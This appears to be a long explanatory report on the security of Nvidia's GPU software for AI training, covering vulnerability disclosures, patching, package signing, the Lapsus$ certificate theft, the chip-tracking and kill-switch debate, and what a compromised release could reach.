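Nvidia's policy doesn't promise a fix for every flaw or set a deadline for fixes. Nvidia took about four months to fix the nvdisasm flaw that Talos reported in May 2025. Its bulletins leave out details that could help attackers, and it doesn't share the findings of its internal security tests. A user may therefore learn that a driver sometimes keeps using memory it has already released, but not which function does so.

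The public CVE database can lag behind Nvidia's bulletins. Nvidia announced a set of driver flaws on 19 May 2026, but the record for one of them, in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24193 (GCVE-0-2026-24193)* (2026), dates from 26 May. An operator who watched only that database would have learned of the flaw a week late. Since October 2026, Nvidia has also published bulletins on GitHub in machine-readable formats, so operators can check them automatically.

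Nvidia used to tell researchers that it had no bug bounty programme to reward them for reporting flaws. In July 2025 it began working with Intigriti, a company that runs such programmes. Barlow (2025), in *Intigriti teams with NVIDIA to launch bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure program*, announced private programmes with rewards and an unpaid one that covers everything Nvidia makes. A public programme now offers $150 to $15,000 for flaws in the CUDA Toolkit and the Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs.

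Nvidia excludes standalone tools for inspecting compiled code, such as nvdisasm, from the public programme because they play no part in compiling a program. The exclusion makes sense for most users, who never run nvdisasm. But auditors use these tools on files they don't trust, and the programme gives researchers no financial reason to make them safer.

### What an attacker needs first

Attackers can't exploit most of the published CUDA and driver flaws directly over the internet. They must either get someone to open a malicious file or have local access, meaning they can run code on the machine.

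In September 2025, Nvidia's *Security Bulletin* (2025) disclosed 11 flaws in the CUDA Toolkit. Five were in nvdisasm and three in cuobjdump. Two of these eight could let a malicious file run code with the user's privileges, and the others could crash the tool. The remaining three were in nvJPEG, a library that encodes and decodes JPEG images on the GPU. All three could cause a crash, and two could also leak data. A company that trains a model on images from the web should take the nvJPEG flaws more seriously, since those images are files made by strangers.

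Later CUDA Toolkit bulletins follow a similar pattern. Four flaws that Nvidia disclosed in January 2026 were in Nsight, a set of developer tools, according to heise's *Security gaps*. Nvidia issued another bulletin on 3 November 2026. For that day, stack.watch, a site that tracks CVE records, lists only one CUDA Toolkit flaw, a division by zero in nvJPEG that might cause a crash.

Driver flaws can be more serious because the kernel module has full control of the machine. On 30 September 2026 Nvidia disclosed 98 flaws in its "display driver", which is what it calls the ordinary GPU driver, even on data-centre machines without a screen. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reported that 63 of the flaws were high severity and 35 medium, and that they affected the kernel-mode layer and firmware, among other parts. The flaws included memory errors and faulty access checks that could let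 an attacker run code or gain higher privileges.

Nvidia disclosed 16 more flaws that day in vGPU, software that divides a GPU among virtual machines. One of them scored 9.9, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026). That flaw matters to cloud companies that rent out shares of a GPU, but not to a cluster that doesn't use vGPU.

| Software | Published flaws | What the attacker usually needs | Worst listed result |
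|---|---|---|---|
| nvdisasm and cuobjdump | 8 in September 2025 | A user who opens a malicious file | Code runs with the user's privileges |
| nvJPEG | 3 in September 2025, 1 in November 2026 | A specially made image or chosen image dimensions | Crash or leaked data |
| Driver | 15 in May 2026, 98 in September 2026 | Local access | Code execution or higher privileges |
| Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training framework | 6 in October and November 2026 | A user who loads a malicious file | Code execution or higher privileges |
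| AIStore, Nvidia's storage system for AI data | 8 in October 2026 | A network connection to the system | Code execution or higher privileges |

People disagree about how serious a local flaw is. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) rates all 15 of the May driver flaws low, but Nvidia gave one of them, CVE-2026-24187, a severity score of 8.8. On Nvidia's developer forum, someone who manages GPU servers for a financial company asked whether they had to fix that flaw at all, because the servers had no outside connection (*NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*).

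That depends on who can run code on the servers. A university cluster may have hundreds of users, any of whom could lose a password. OSG (2026), which connects research computers at many institutions, rated Nvidia's May flaws high and considered those in the Linux driver the most relevant from its point of view. On a cluster where one trusted team trains one model, an attacker would first have to get in, perhaps through a malicious Python package. A driver flaw could then turn a restricted account into full control of the machine. Disconnecting the cluster from the internet makes getting in harder, but it doesn't stop someone who already has an account.

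These flaws were accidents, and a published flaw is not evidence of an attack. The US agency CISA found no known exploitation of CVE-2026-24193, according to CIRCL's record of the flaw.

Software around the CUDA stack can be easier to attack. Attackers needed no account to exploit five of the eight AIStore flaws, and three Megatron-LM flaws could let a malicious checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) run code when someone loaded it. An operator who patched only the driver and CUDA would have left these flaws unfixed.

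### Why the number of flaws rose

stack.watch counts 34 Nvidia vulnerabilities in 2024, 174 in 2025 and 418 in 2026 up to 20 November. The figure for 2024 is too low. Nvidia's acknowledgements page credits people with 39 CVEs for that year, and it doesn't necessarily cover every flaw. The same page credits nearly 140 for 2025, which suggests that the total grew about three and a half times that year rather than five. It lists roughly 150 more for the first eight months of 2026.

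Part of the recent growth comes from a longer list of products. Of the 50 newest flaws on stack.watch's page, published between 13 October and 17 November 2026, 13 were in OpenShell, which runs AI agents in restricted environments. Another eight were in AIStore and eight in Slurm, a program that assigns jobs to machines in a cluster. Slurm is over twenty years old, but its flaws now add to Nvidia's total because Nvidia bought its developer in December 2025. Together, these three account for 29 of the 50 flaws, almost as many as stack.watch counts for all of Nvidia in 2024. Only one of the 50 was in the CUDA Toolkit, and none was in the driver.

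Many new entries have little to do with training. For example, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (August 2026) covered the DGX Spark desktop computer, OpenShell, and software that manages cluster networks.

But new products can't explain why the number of driver flaws rose from 15 in the May bulletin to 98 in September's. If stack.watch included all 114 flaws disclosed on 30 September, they make up more than a quarter of its 2026 total and nearly half of the increase over 2025.

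The programmes with Intigriti probably contributed, because they began in the middle of the period and made it easier to report flaws in any Nvidia product. The public rewards explain less, because they don't cover OpenShell, AIStore or Slurm. The average severity score on stack.watch rose from 6.7 in 2025 to 7.3 in 2026, which doesn't suggest that Nvidia simply started to publish more trivial flaws.

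There is less direct evidence for AI-assisted discovery. On its acknowledgements page, Nvidia lists an automated discovery engine, Atuin, among the finders of one CVE and thanks an AI agent from the security company Wiz. Other researchers may have used AI without mentioning it. Credit for many CVEs doesn't necessarily indicate AI use. One person received credit for 11 consecutive CVE numbers in 2026, but an Apple security researcher received credit for 26 in 2021, before today's AI tools existed.

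AI may well have helped find the 98 driver flaws, many of which were memory errors of a kind that automated tools can detect, but the totals don't show whether it did. They also don't show that the driver became less safe in 2026, because the flaws may have been there for years.

### What users can repair themselves

If Nvidia discloses a flaw, the simplest response is to install the fixed version. A user who can't do that may be able to edit and rebuild the component, switch off the affected feature or return to an older version.

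| Component | Edit and rebuild | Switch off the affected feature | Return to an older version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCCL | Yes | Often, by excluding an algorithm, protocol or plugin | Yes, for every process in the job |
| Open kernel module | Yes, if the flaw is in the published code | Sometimes, by leaving out an optional module | Only together with the rest of the driver |
| cuDNN | Frontend only | Often, because PyTorch has other implementations | Yes, if PyTorch supports the older version |
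| GSP firmware | No, because the GPU rejects altered firmware | Only on some GPUs, with the closed kernel modules | Only together with the rest of the driver |

NCCL gives users the most freedom to fix flaws themselves, because a programmer who finds a memory error can correct it, rebuild the library and use it the same day. Neither NCCL nor cuDNN appears in stack.watch's list of Nvidia products with vulnerabilities. This could mean that they have few security flaws, that researchers have paid them less attention, or that Nvidia reports their flaws under other names.

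Repairing the kernel module takes more work. A bulletin doesn't identify the faulty lines, so an operator who wants a minimal repair has to compare Nvidia's source snapshots from before and after the fix and pick out the right change from all the others. The operator can then copy it into the old source and rebuild the module, leaving the user-space driver and firmware unchanged. If the machine uses Secure Boot, which can stop Linux from loading unsigned modules, the operator also has to sign the rebuilt module with a key that the machine accepts.

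This method doesn't work for a flaw in the firmware or the user-space driver. The operator can limit who runs code on the machine until Nvidia releases a fix, but can't remove the flaw.

Several of the September 2025 flaws affected every CUDA Toolkit before 13.0, according to Tenable's *NVIDIA CUDA Toolkit < 13.0 Multiple Vulnerabilities*. They included flaws in nvJPEG. Nvidia also dropped library support for Volta GPUs in CUDA 13.0, so a company that decoded training images on those GPUs couldn't just upgrade. It could decode the images on a CPU with another library, although this might be slower.

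Linux distributors usually patch open-source programs for their users, but they can't patch Nvidia's closed tools. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-23248* (2025) concerns a flaw in nvdisasm that Nvidia disclosed in September 2025. In April 2026, Ubuntu still listed its CUDA packages as needing evaluation. The flaw's severity score was only 3.3, so Ubuntu had more urgent work, but a volunteer couldn't have sped up the process by sending a patch.

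### Why driver versions have to match

The kernel module, user-space driver and GSP firmware communicate in internal formats that Nvidia can change with any release, so Nvidia ships them as a set. When a program first uses the GPU, the driver checks that the user-space part and the kernel module have the same version number. If they don't, the program stops with an error.

Operators often encounter this mismatch after an automatic update, which replaces the driver's files on disk while Linux keeps the old kernel module in memory. Jobs already running continue because they loaded the old user-space driver before the update. New jobs fail because they load the new user-space driver, which doesn't match the old kernel module. To fix this, the operator has to stop every program that uses the GPUs and reload the module, or restart the machine.

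Nvidia allows one exception on data-centre GPUs, where a compatibility package lets a newer user-space driver work with certain older kernel modules so programs can use a newer CUDA version. But the old kernel module stays in place, along with any flaws in it.

The libraries above the driver have looser requirements, so an operator can usually install a newer driver without changing cuBLAS, cuDNN or NCCL. Nvidia also maintains several driver branches at once, and OSG listed fixes for the May 2026 flaws in R535, R580 and R595. A cluster on R535 could get the fixes without taking on everything Nvidia had added in R595. But all processes in a job need the same NCCL version, so an operator can't upgrade NCCL machine by machine while the job runs.

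### The cost of updating during a run

Updating a machine's driver interrupts its GPU work, and in an ordinary training run all the other machines then stop at the next all-reduce. The operator can save a checkpoint, stop the job, update the machines and resume.

The lost time is often small. If 16,384 GPUs stand idle for half an hour, the company loses 8,192 GPU-hours, or 0.04% of a 54-day run. Interruptions are common anyway. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on about that many GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of them, for reasons that included firmware upgrades.

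A stronger reason to wait is that an update can change the run itself. A new driver or cuDNN version may run different GPU code, so the same batch can produce slightly different gradients. The new version may also introduce faults, such as the cache fault in cuDNN 9.22. If the loss rises a day after an update, engineers have to investigate the new software as well as the data and a possible GPU failure.

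Many operators therefore wait until a run ends to update. This is sensible for a flaw in nvdisasm, which the run doesn't use. A driver flaw is harder to ignore, because attackers can compare the old and new kernel-module source as soon as Nvidia publishes the fix. If a run has two months left, attackers have two months to use what they learn against the unpatched cluster. Copying only the kernel-module fix into the old version would change the least, but few operators have staff who can write and test such a patch.

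### One vendor team or many repairers

There is a good case for leaving most repairs to Nvidia. Its engineers have the full source code and hardware designs, and they can test a fix on many GPU models before releasing it. An outsider who edits the kernel module can read only part of the system and might cause a crash or introduce another flaw. Nvidia also has an Offensive Security Research team that attacks the company's own products, and it received credit for 14 CVEs in Nvidia's 2025 acknowledgements. When 98 driver flaws need fixing at once, separate teams at hundreds of companies probably couldn't do better than one tested release.

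But Nvidia also decides how soon to fix a flaw, which older versions the fix covers and how much to tell users, and its policy allows it to leave a flaw unfixed. A company with one old GPU generation and a training run that must not change has different needs from most customers. It might be willing to pay an outside specialist to correct ten lines of cuDNN, but no specialist can rebuild cuDNN without Nvidia's source code.

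NCCL users can install an official release, or patch an urgent flaw themselves and drop the patch when Nvidia releases its own fix. Nvidia could make the kernel modules easier to repair by publishing each security fix as a separate patch for the driver branches it supports. Operators could then fix a flaw without changing the rest of the driver. Attackers would find each fix a little faster, but they can already look for it by comparing source snapshots.

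## How do Nvidia's releases reach a cluster, and what do their signatures prove?

A training machine usually gets its Nvidia software by more than one route. An administrator might install the driver from Nvidia's own package repository, while a researcher on the same machine installs PyTorch with pip, Python's package installer, which also downloads cuBLAS, cuDNN and NCCL from PyPI. Each route has its own owner and its own checks:

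| Route | Who controls the key or account | What the publisher signs | What the installer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's repository for Ubuntu and Debian | Nvidia | A file that covers the package index | That signature, then the hash of the index and of each package |
| Nvidia's repository for Red Hat, Fedora and SUSE | Nvidia | Each package | The signature on each package |
| PyPI | Nvidia, through an account on PyPI | Usually nothing | The hash that PyPI lists |
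| conda | Nvidia, Anaconda or the volunteers of conda-forge | Usually nothing | The hash in the channel's index |
| Container images from Nvidia's registry, NGC | Nvidia | Many of the images | The hash of each layer; the signature only if the operator sets this up |
| Linux distributions | The distribution's maker | The index or the packages | The same as for Nvidia's repositories, but with the distribution's key |
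| Cloud machine images | The cloud company | Varies | Nothing of Nvidia's; the user chooses an image and trusts its owner |
| GSP firmware, inside the driver package | Nvidia | The firmware file | The GPU checks the signature itself |

### From Nvidia's servers to the machine

Nvidia distributes cuDNN and NCCL through the same Linux repository as the CUDA toolkit, as Nvidia's *Updating the CUDA Linux GPG Repository Key* (2022) explains. Ubuntu's installer, apt, starts from a small file that Nvidia signs, which contains the hash of the package index. The index contains the hash of every package. In a user's log posted under Nvidia's *Notice* (2022), the signed file was 1,575 bytes long and the index 481 KB. If someone alters a package, its hash no longer matches the index. If they also alter the index, it no longer matches the signed file, and they would need Nvidia's private key to sign a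 new one.

Nvidia signs each package for Red Hat systems. In Nvidia's forum discussion *Updating the CUDA Linux GPG Repository Key*, an employee posted the settings file that a machine should have. It turns on the signature check and gives the address of the public key, which is on the same server as the packages. An attacker who controlled the server could therefore offer a malicious package and a matching key to someone installing CUDA for the first time. Machines that already have Nvidia's key are safer, because the installer shows the fingerprint of any new key and asks the administrator whether to accept it.

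The security of Nvidia's packages on PyPI depends more on its account than on signing keys. pip checks each download against the hash that PyPI lists, but if an attacker took over Nvidia's account and uploaded a malicious file, PyPI would list the matching hash for that file. PyPI limits the damage a little because it doesn't allow a file to be replaced under the same name, so the attacker would have to add a new one. PyTorch's packages usually require exact versions of Nvidia's libraries, which would also keep a newly uploaded version from reaching most PyTorch users automatically. A developer can also record the expected hashes in a file, and pip will then reject anything else.

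Conda users can get Nvidia's libraries from different channels, which are collections of packages. Nvidia runs one channel, and volunteers run another, conda-forge, where they repackage Nvidia's binaries. The volunteers' public recipes list the original file and its hash, so readers can see which Nvidia file went into a package, but not what the file does.

A container image packs a program with its libraries, so one download can bring in cuBLAS, cuDNN, NCCL and part of a Linux distribution. The driver still comes from the host machine. Users often request an image by its tag, a label such as a version number, but the publisher can move that tag to a different image. The image's digest, a hash of its contents, always identifies the same image.

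Nvidia's software can also reach users through a Linux distribution or a cloud company. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, signs the driver packages in its own archive and signs copies of the kernel modules so that they load on machines with Secure Boot. An operator who rents a machine with the driver already installed relies on the cloud company to have checked Nvidia's files when it built the image. These organisations can hold back a release that causes problems, but they can't inspect the closed-source parts any better than their customers can.

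The GPU's check on GSP firmware is the strictest. An administrator can configure apt to ignore a bad signature, but can't make the GPU ignore one or accept their own key.

### What a valid signature proves

A publisher signs a file with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the signer was Nvidia, that the build machine was free of tampering or that the code is safe.

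| What went wrong | Does the signature check catch it? |
|---|---|
| Someone alters a package on a mirror or in transit | Yes |
| A mirror keeps serving an old release with known flaws | Not reliably, because the old signature is still valid |
| Someone steals the private key and signs a malicious package | No |
| Someone alters the code before Nvidia signs it | No |
| Nvidia makes a mistake | No |
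| Nvidia makes a harmful change deliberately | No |

Mistakes are the usual problem. The cuBLAS fault that could give wrong matrix products shipped in genuine Nvidia releases, so checking signatures would not have protected users.

Software makers can also show where a binary came from with a build attestation, a signed statement in which a build system records which source code it used and which file it produced. PyPI has accepted attestations since 2024, but Nvidia's CUDA libraries there still had none in 2025, and Nvidia doesn't appear to publish them for its Linux packages either. They would be most useful for NCCL, where they could link a compiled package to a particular version of the public source. Even for cuBLAS, whose source is secret, an attestation could expose a file that someone had built outside Nvidia's usual system and uploaded with a stolen password. But users would have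 to check for it themselves, since pip doesn't do so by default.

Nvidia supplies a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components, for some of its enterprise containers. The list helps an operator find, for example, an old compression library with a known flaw, but it can't reveal that someone has altered a component. Reproducible builds would give the strongest evidence, but Nvidia offers no documented way to match its NCCL, kernel-module, cuBLAS or cuDNN backend binaries to their source.

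### The Lapsus$ theft

In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's systems. Nvidia confirmed on 1 March that the intruders had taken employees' login details and some proprietary information. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reported that they had purportedly taken 1 TB of data, including hardware schematics, firmware, drivers and information about employees. The group threatened to publish everything unless Nvidia made its GPU drivers open source on all operating systems by 4 March, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022). Nvidia published its open kernel modules that May, but there is no evidence that the threat was the reason.

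Lapsus$'s leak included two Nvidia code-signing certificates, along with what criminals needed to sign files with them. A code-signing certificate links a public key to a company's name, so that Windows can show users who made a program. Both certificates had expired. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) reported that one was valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018.

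Thieves could still use Nvidia's two stolen certificates after they had expired. Windows normally accepts a driver with an expired certificate only if a trusted timestamp proves that the developer signed it before the expiry date. But Microsoft had made an exception for certificates issued before 29 July 2015, so that old devices would keep working, and both of Nvidia's were issued before then, one of them by two days.

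The first malware signed with the certificates appeared one day after the leak, according to ThreatDown. It included Mimikatz, a program that extracts passwords from a computer's memory, and KDU, which Tom's Hardware describes as a rootkit (software that hides deep inside an operating system). Other signed files included cryptocurrency miners, remote-access trojans and beacons for Cobalt Strike, a tool that intruders use to control machines they have broken into. All the malware that Tom's Hardware reported used the certificate that expired in 2014.

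Microsoft could stop Windows from trusting the certificates, but this risked blocking genuine old Nvidia drivers. In the meantime, administrators could write their own rules about which Nvidia drivers to allow. ThreatDown pointed out that antivirus programs could still recognise the malware, whatever its signature.

The criminals used the stolen certificates to sign their own programs, which they had to get onto victims' computers by some means other than a CUDA release. There is no public evidence that Lapsus$ altered any software on Nvidia's download servers. The certificates also would not have gotten a malicious package past apt on a Linux training cluster, because apt checks packages against a different kind of key. The theft does show that an outsider could reach signing material inside Nvidia, and that a valid Nvidia signature can appear on a program Nvidia never made.

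### The new repository key of April 2022

On 27 April 2022 Nvidia began replacing the key it used to sign its Linux packages. It retired the old key, 7fa2af80, and introduced one new key for Debian and Ubuntu and another for Red Hat, Fedora and SUSE. Nvidia said in its notice that the change was for the security and reliability of its repositories. It didn't mention the Lapsus$ theft two months earlier, and the timing alone doesn't establish a link.

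Machines without the new key could no longer install or update packages from the repository. The change also broke container builds, because older Nvidia images still contained the old key. Nvidia told users to download the new key with wget, but some users' images didn't include that program. To install it, they had to refresh apt's package lists, which failed without the new key.

Some clusters had trouble starting their drivers because the GPU Operator, Nvidia's software for managing GPUs on clusters that run containers, stopped when it couldn't verify the driver packages it was downloading on Ubuntu. Nvidia fixed this by publishing new driver images under the existing tags, and told administrators to change a setting so their machines would download the images again. As a result, two machines could request the same tag and get different software, depending on when they had downloaded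 it.

Other users had the new key but still got errors. For a time, Nvidia's delivery network served an index of 631,054 bytes, while the signed file listed one of 481,481 bytes. apt rejected the index, as it would one altered by an attacker. One user on a Red Hat-type system deleted the old key, but the installer downloaded it again because an old settings file still contained its address.

Some users turned the checks off in response to these errors. One popular set of commands on Nvidia's forum made apt accept unsigned packages until the new key was in place, then reinstalled the old key, which Nvidia had asked users to delete. Another user fixed the problem by setting gpgcheck to 0, which disables signature checks on packages from that repository until someone turns them back on. An Nvidia employee replied that the check was an important security feature and advised against disabling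 it.

The official instructions had a weakness too. They told Ubuntu users to download a package containing the new key and install it with dpkg, which doesn't normally check signatures, so users had to trust Nvidia's website and the encrypted connection to it. An attacker who took over the website could have published almost identical instructions with their own key. A publisher can reduce this risk by distributing the new key in a package signed with the old one well before the switch, provided nobody has stolen the old key.

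### When Nvidia makes the change itself

Signatures protect users from people who pretend to be Nvidia, but not from changes that Nvidia makes to how a GPU works, by choice or on a government's order.

Nvidia has already released software that deliberately slows down one kind of work. In February 2021 it launched the RTX 3060, a gaming card, with a driver that detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. Nvidia wanted the cards to go to gamers rather than miners. It announced the limit and said that checks between the driver, chip and firmware would prevent users from removing it. The following month Nvidia accidentally published a developer driver that removed the limit in some set-ups. Lapsus$ later demanded that Nvidia remove the limit from its other cards.

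The mining limit is a documented case of genuine Nvidia software recognising what a program was doing and slowing it down. It wasn't a secret backdoor, and it didn't affect data-centre GPUs. A similar limit on AI training is possible, but there is no public evidence of one.

A government could also require Nvidia by law to add a hidden function to its firmware, and the GPU would accept the new firmware because Nvidia had signed it. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the US Senate in December 2026 that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He was speaking mainly about export controls and didn't say that any government had asked for a hidden function.

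### China's questions about the H20

The H20 is a data-centre GPU Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export limits. On 31 July 2025, shortly after the US government said it would allow sales to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's alleged backdoor risks, with supporting documents. A backdoor is a hidden way to get into or control a system. The regulator cited US lawmakers who wanted location tracking in advanced chips. It also said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

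Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors for remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, said they have no kill switches either, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Reber argued that a built-in kill switch would give hackers a single weakness to attack in every chip. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that let the US government read users' messages and that researchers found to have security flaws. He also distinguished kill switches from phone-finding software, which owners can choose to use.

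The Chinese regulator's evidence was weak. It published no code, network traffic or chip analysis with its summons. Some American lawmakers had proposed location tracking in future chips, which if anything suggests that they didn't think existing ones had it. China also had commercial and political reasons to discourage its companies from buying American GPUs.

Nvidia's denial is hard to check, though, because the GSP firmware and the chip designs are secret. Researchers could watch a machine's network traffic for unexplained messages, and disconnecting a cluster from outside networks would make it hard to shut down remotely. But neither step can rule out a function that waits for a certain date or command. There is no public evidence that the H20 has a backdoor or a kill switch, but no independent audit has ruled them out.

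### How a chip could prove where it is

The American proposal that China cited is the Chip Security Act. Eight House members introduced it in May 2025, a few days after a Senate version, to stop smugglers from taking restricted chips to China (Reuters, 2025, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*). That month, Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" of such smuggling (The Wire China, *To Track or Not to Track*). By December 2026 he had changed his view and told senators he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

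One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to reply to a message. A trusted server sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU signs it with a secret key of its own and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

d = 200 × t / 2 = 100t km

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a GPU in 5 milliseconds, the GPU must be within about 500 km. It can't be in Beijing, roughly 4,500 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 45 milliseconds. It could be in Malaysia, though, so one server isn't enough to identify the country. A slow reply proves much less, since a busy network can delay a message from a nearby chip. The method also assumes that nobody has copied the GPU's secret key to another machine.

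Supporters of the bill say the tracking technology is ready. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that chip tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

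The Chip Security Act wouldn't necessarily require new code in every GPU. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go abroad. This could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic data centre inspections would count. Rehman objects that inspectors need to arrive at random times, because smugglers could otherwise prepare for them.

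The dispute over kill switches is partly about the bill's wording. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says it explicitly forbids them. But the passage it quotes only bars reading the act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's abilities, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area.) That passage keeps the government from using the act to demand a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid Nvidia to build one.

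The proposal is close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval was needed, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has yet to vote on the final text.

### Nvidia's location software

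Nvidia already has a location tool, called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as a service that customers could choose to install to monitor their GPUs, and said the software could report on a GPU but not change its settings. Martin (2026) notes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free. It estimates location from data that the servers report and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

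On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The companies will use it to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the number was growing.

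Nvidia announced the requirement publicly, the software runs on the customer's servers, and reporting a chip's location doesn't give anyone control over it, so this isn't a backdoor in the sense China alleged. But Reber had defended phone-finding software on the grounds that the phone's owner chooses to use it, and a neocloud that must run Fleet Intelligence no longer has that choice.

The tool is also limited as a defence against smuggling, because a smuggler can leave it off. Investigators would then have to notice that the GPUs had stopped reporting and go looking for them. Nvidia says it will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. Building the check into the firmware would make it harder to avoid, but would also put it in code that customers can neither read nor replace.

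## What could a compromised Nvidia release reach?

There is no public evidence that anyone has put malicious code into an official release of CUDA, cuDNN, NCCL or Nvidia's data-centre driver. Estimates of what such a release could do therefore have to be based on where each component runs and what attackers have done with other companies' software. The lack of evidence is somewhat more reassuring for NCCL, whose source anyone can read, than for cuBLAS, where a change could go unnoticed for a long time.

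Two recent reports about Nvidia concern possible data theft, not altered software. In November 2026, a ransomware group called The Gentlemen added Nvidia to its leak site, and Nvidia confirmed that it was investigating a possible breach at a third party, according to Fadilpašić's *Nvidia confirms it is investigating possible third-party data breach* (2026). Eleven days later, Fadilpašić's *Nvidia reportedly hit by another data breach* (2026) reported that another group, INC Ransom, claimed to have taken more than 600 GB. Stolen data can, however, include the passwords and keys that an attacker would need to alter software.

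Outsiders also upload packages with Nvidia-like names to PyPI. OSV's *MAL-2026-11425* (2026) describes one called nvtorch-oot-nightly, which contacted a remote server as soon as someone installed it. Another, cosmos-cuda, sent out the names of the user, the machine and the current folder, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-10617* (2026). These packages don't alter Nvidia's own files.

The package nvidia-nat-semantic-kernel is a less clear case, because its name fits Nvidia's toolkit for AI agents. Corgea's *Malicious code in nvidia-nat-semantic-kernel (PyPI)* flags it for requiring a package whose name is one letter different from a common package's name. The entry doesn't establish who published nvidia-nat-semantic-kernel or whether the misspelled package did any harm. Nvidia-nat-semantic-kernel isn't part of the software that training jobs run on.

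### What an altered component could do

The table compares four places where malicious code could sit. All the entries are possibilities, based on the privileges each component has.

| | cuBLAS or cuDNN | NCCL | Kernel module | GSP firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read weights or data | Yes, anything the training process can read | Yes, including values from other machines | Yes, for every process on the machine | Probably, in GPU memory |
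| Alter results | Yes | Yes, in every copy of the model | Yes | Plausibly |
| Stop a run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control the host | Only with a further flaw or a process that has too many privileges | Same as cuBLAS | Yes | Only if the GPU can reach enough of the machine's main memory |
| Survive reinstallation | Not by itself | Not by itself | Could survive a new driver, but usually not a full wipe | Not by itself |

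An altered cuBLAS would have the same access as the training process. That process may hold the access keys for the company's data storage, and it can often read saved checkpoints, which contain the whole model. Splitting the model across many GPUs therefore offers little protection, even though each process may then hold only a small part of it. For example, a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB, so if 1,024 GPUs share it evenly, each holds about 2 GB.

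Reinstalling a clean version of cuBLAS would remove the malicious code but not the damage to the model. If the code had altered gradients for a month, the errors would be in the weights and in every checkpoint from that month. The developer would have to work out when the bad version was installed, then return to a checkpoint from before that date.

NCCL has the same privileges on each machine, but it handles data from all of them. When a model is split across GPUs, NCCL often carries the weights between them. An altered copy could hide its own messages in the large volume of data NCCL normally sends between machines. It could also easily stop a training run, because a collective operation waits for every participant. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, warns that the failure of a single machine can halt a training run of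 several weeks.

The kernel module could do much more, because the operating system can't restrict it. It could read other users' files, change any program and hide its activity from monitoring software on the same machine. Installing a clean driver might not help, since the malicious module could have altered other parts of Linux. Wiping the disk and reinstalling the operating system would normally remove the malicious code, unless it had also changed firmware.

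A recent break-in in South Korea gives some idea of what an attacker can reach through Nvidia's GPU driver, although it involved a vulnerability rather than a compromised release. On 6 December 2026, NHN Cloud disclosed that an outsider had used a flaw in the driver to enter its data centre in Gwangju, according to *英伟达，直线跳水！其GPU被曝重大安全漏洞* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. The attacker started in a container, and malware then reached the hypervisors, the programs that divide physical servers into virtual machines and keep customers apart.

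*Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the centre serves about 200 institutions and companies, and that some customers' virtual servers had contacted outside machines. NHN Cloud said the contents of services on those servers had been exposed, but that it had found no leak of personal information. It dated the first attempt to 29 November, a week before the disclosure. It hasn't said which driver version or flaw was involved, so other operators can't tell whether they have already fixed it.

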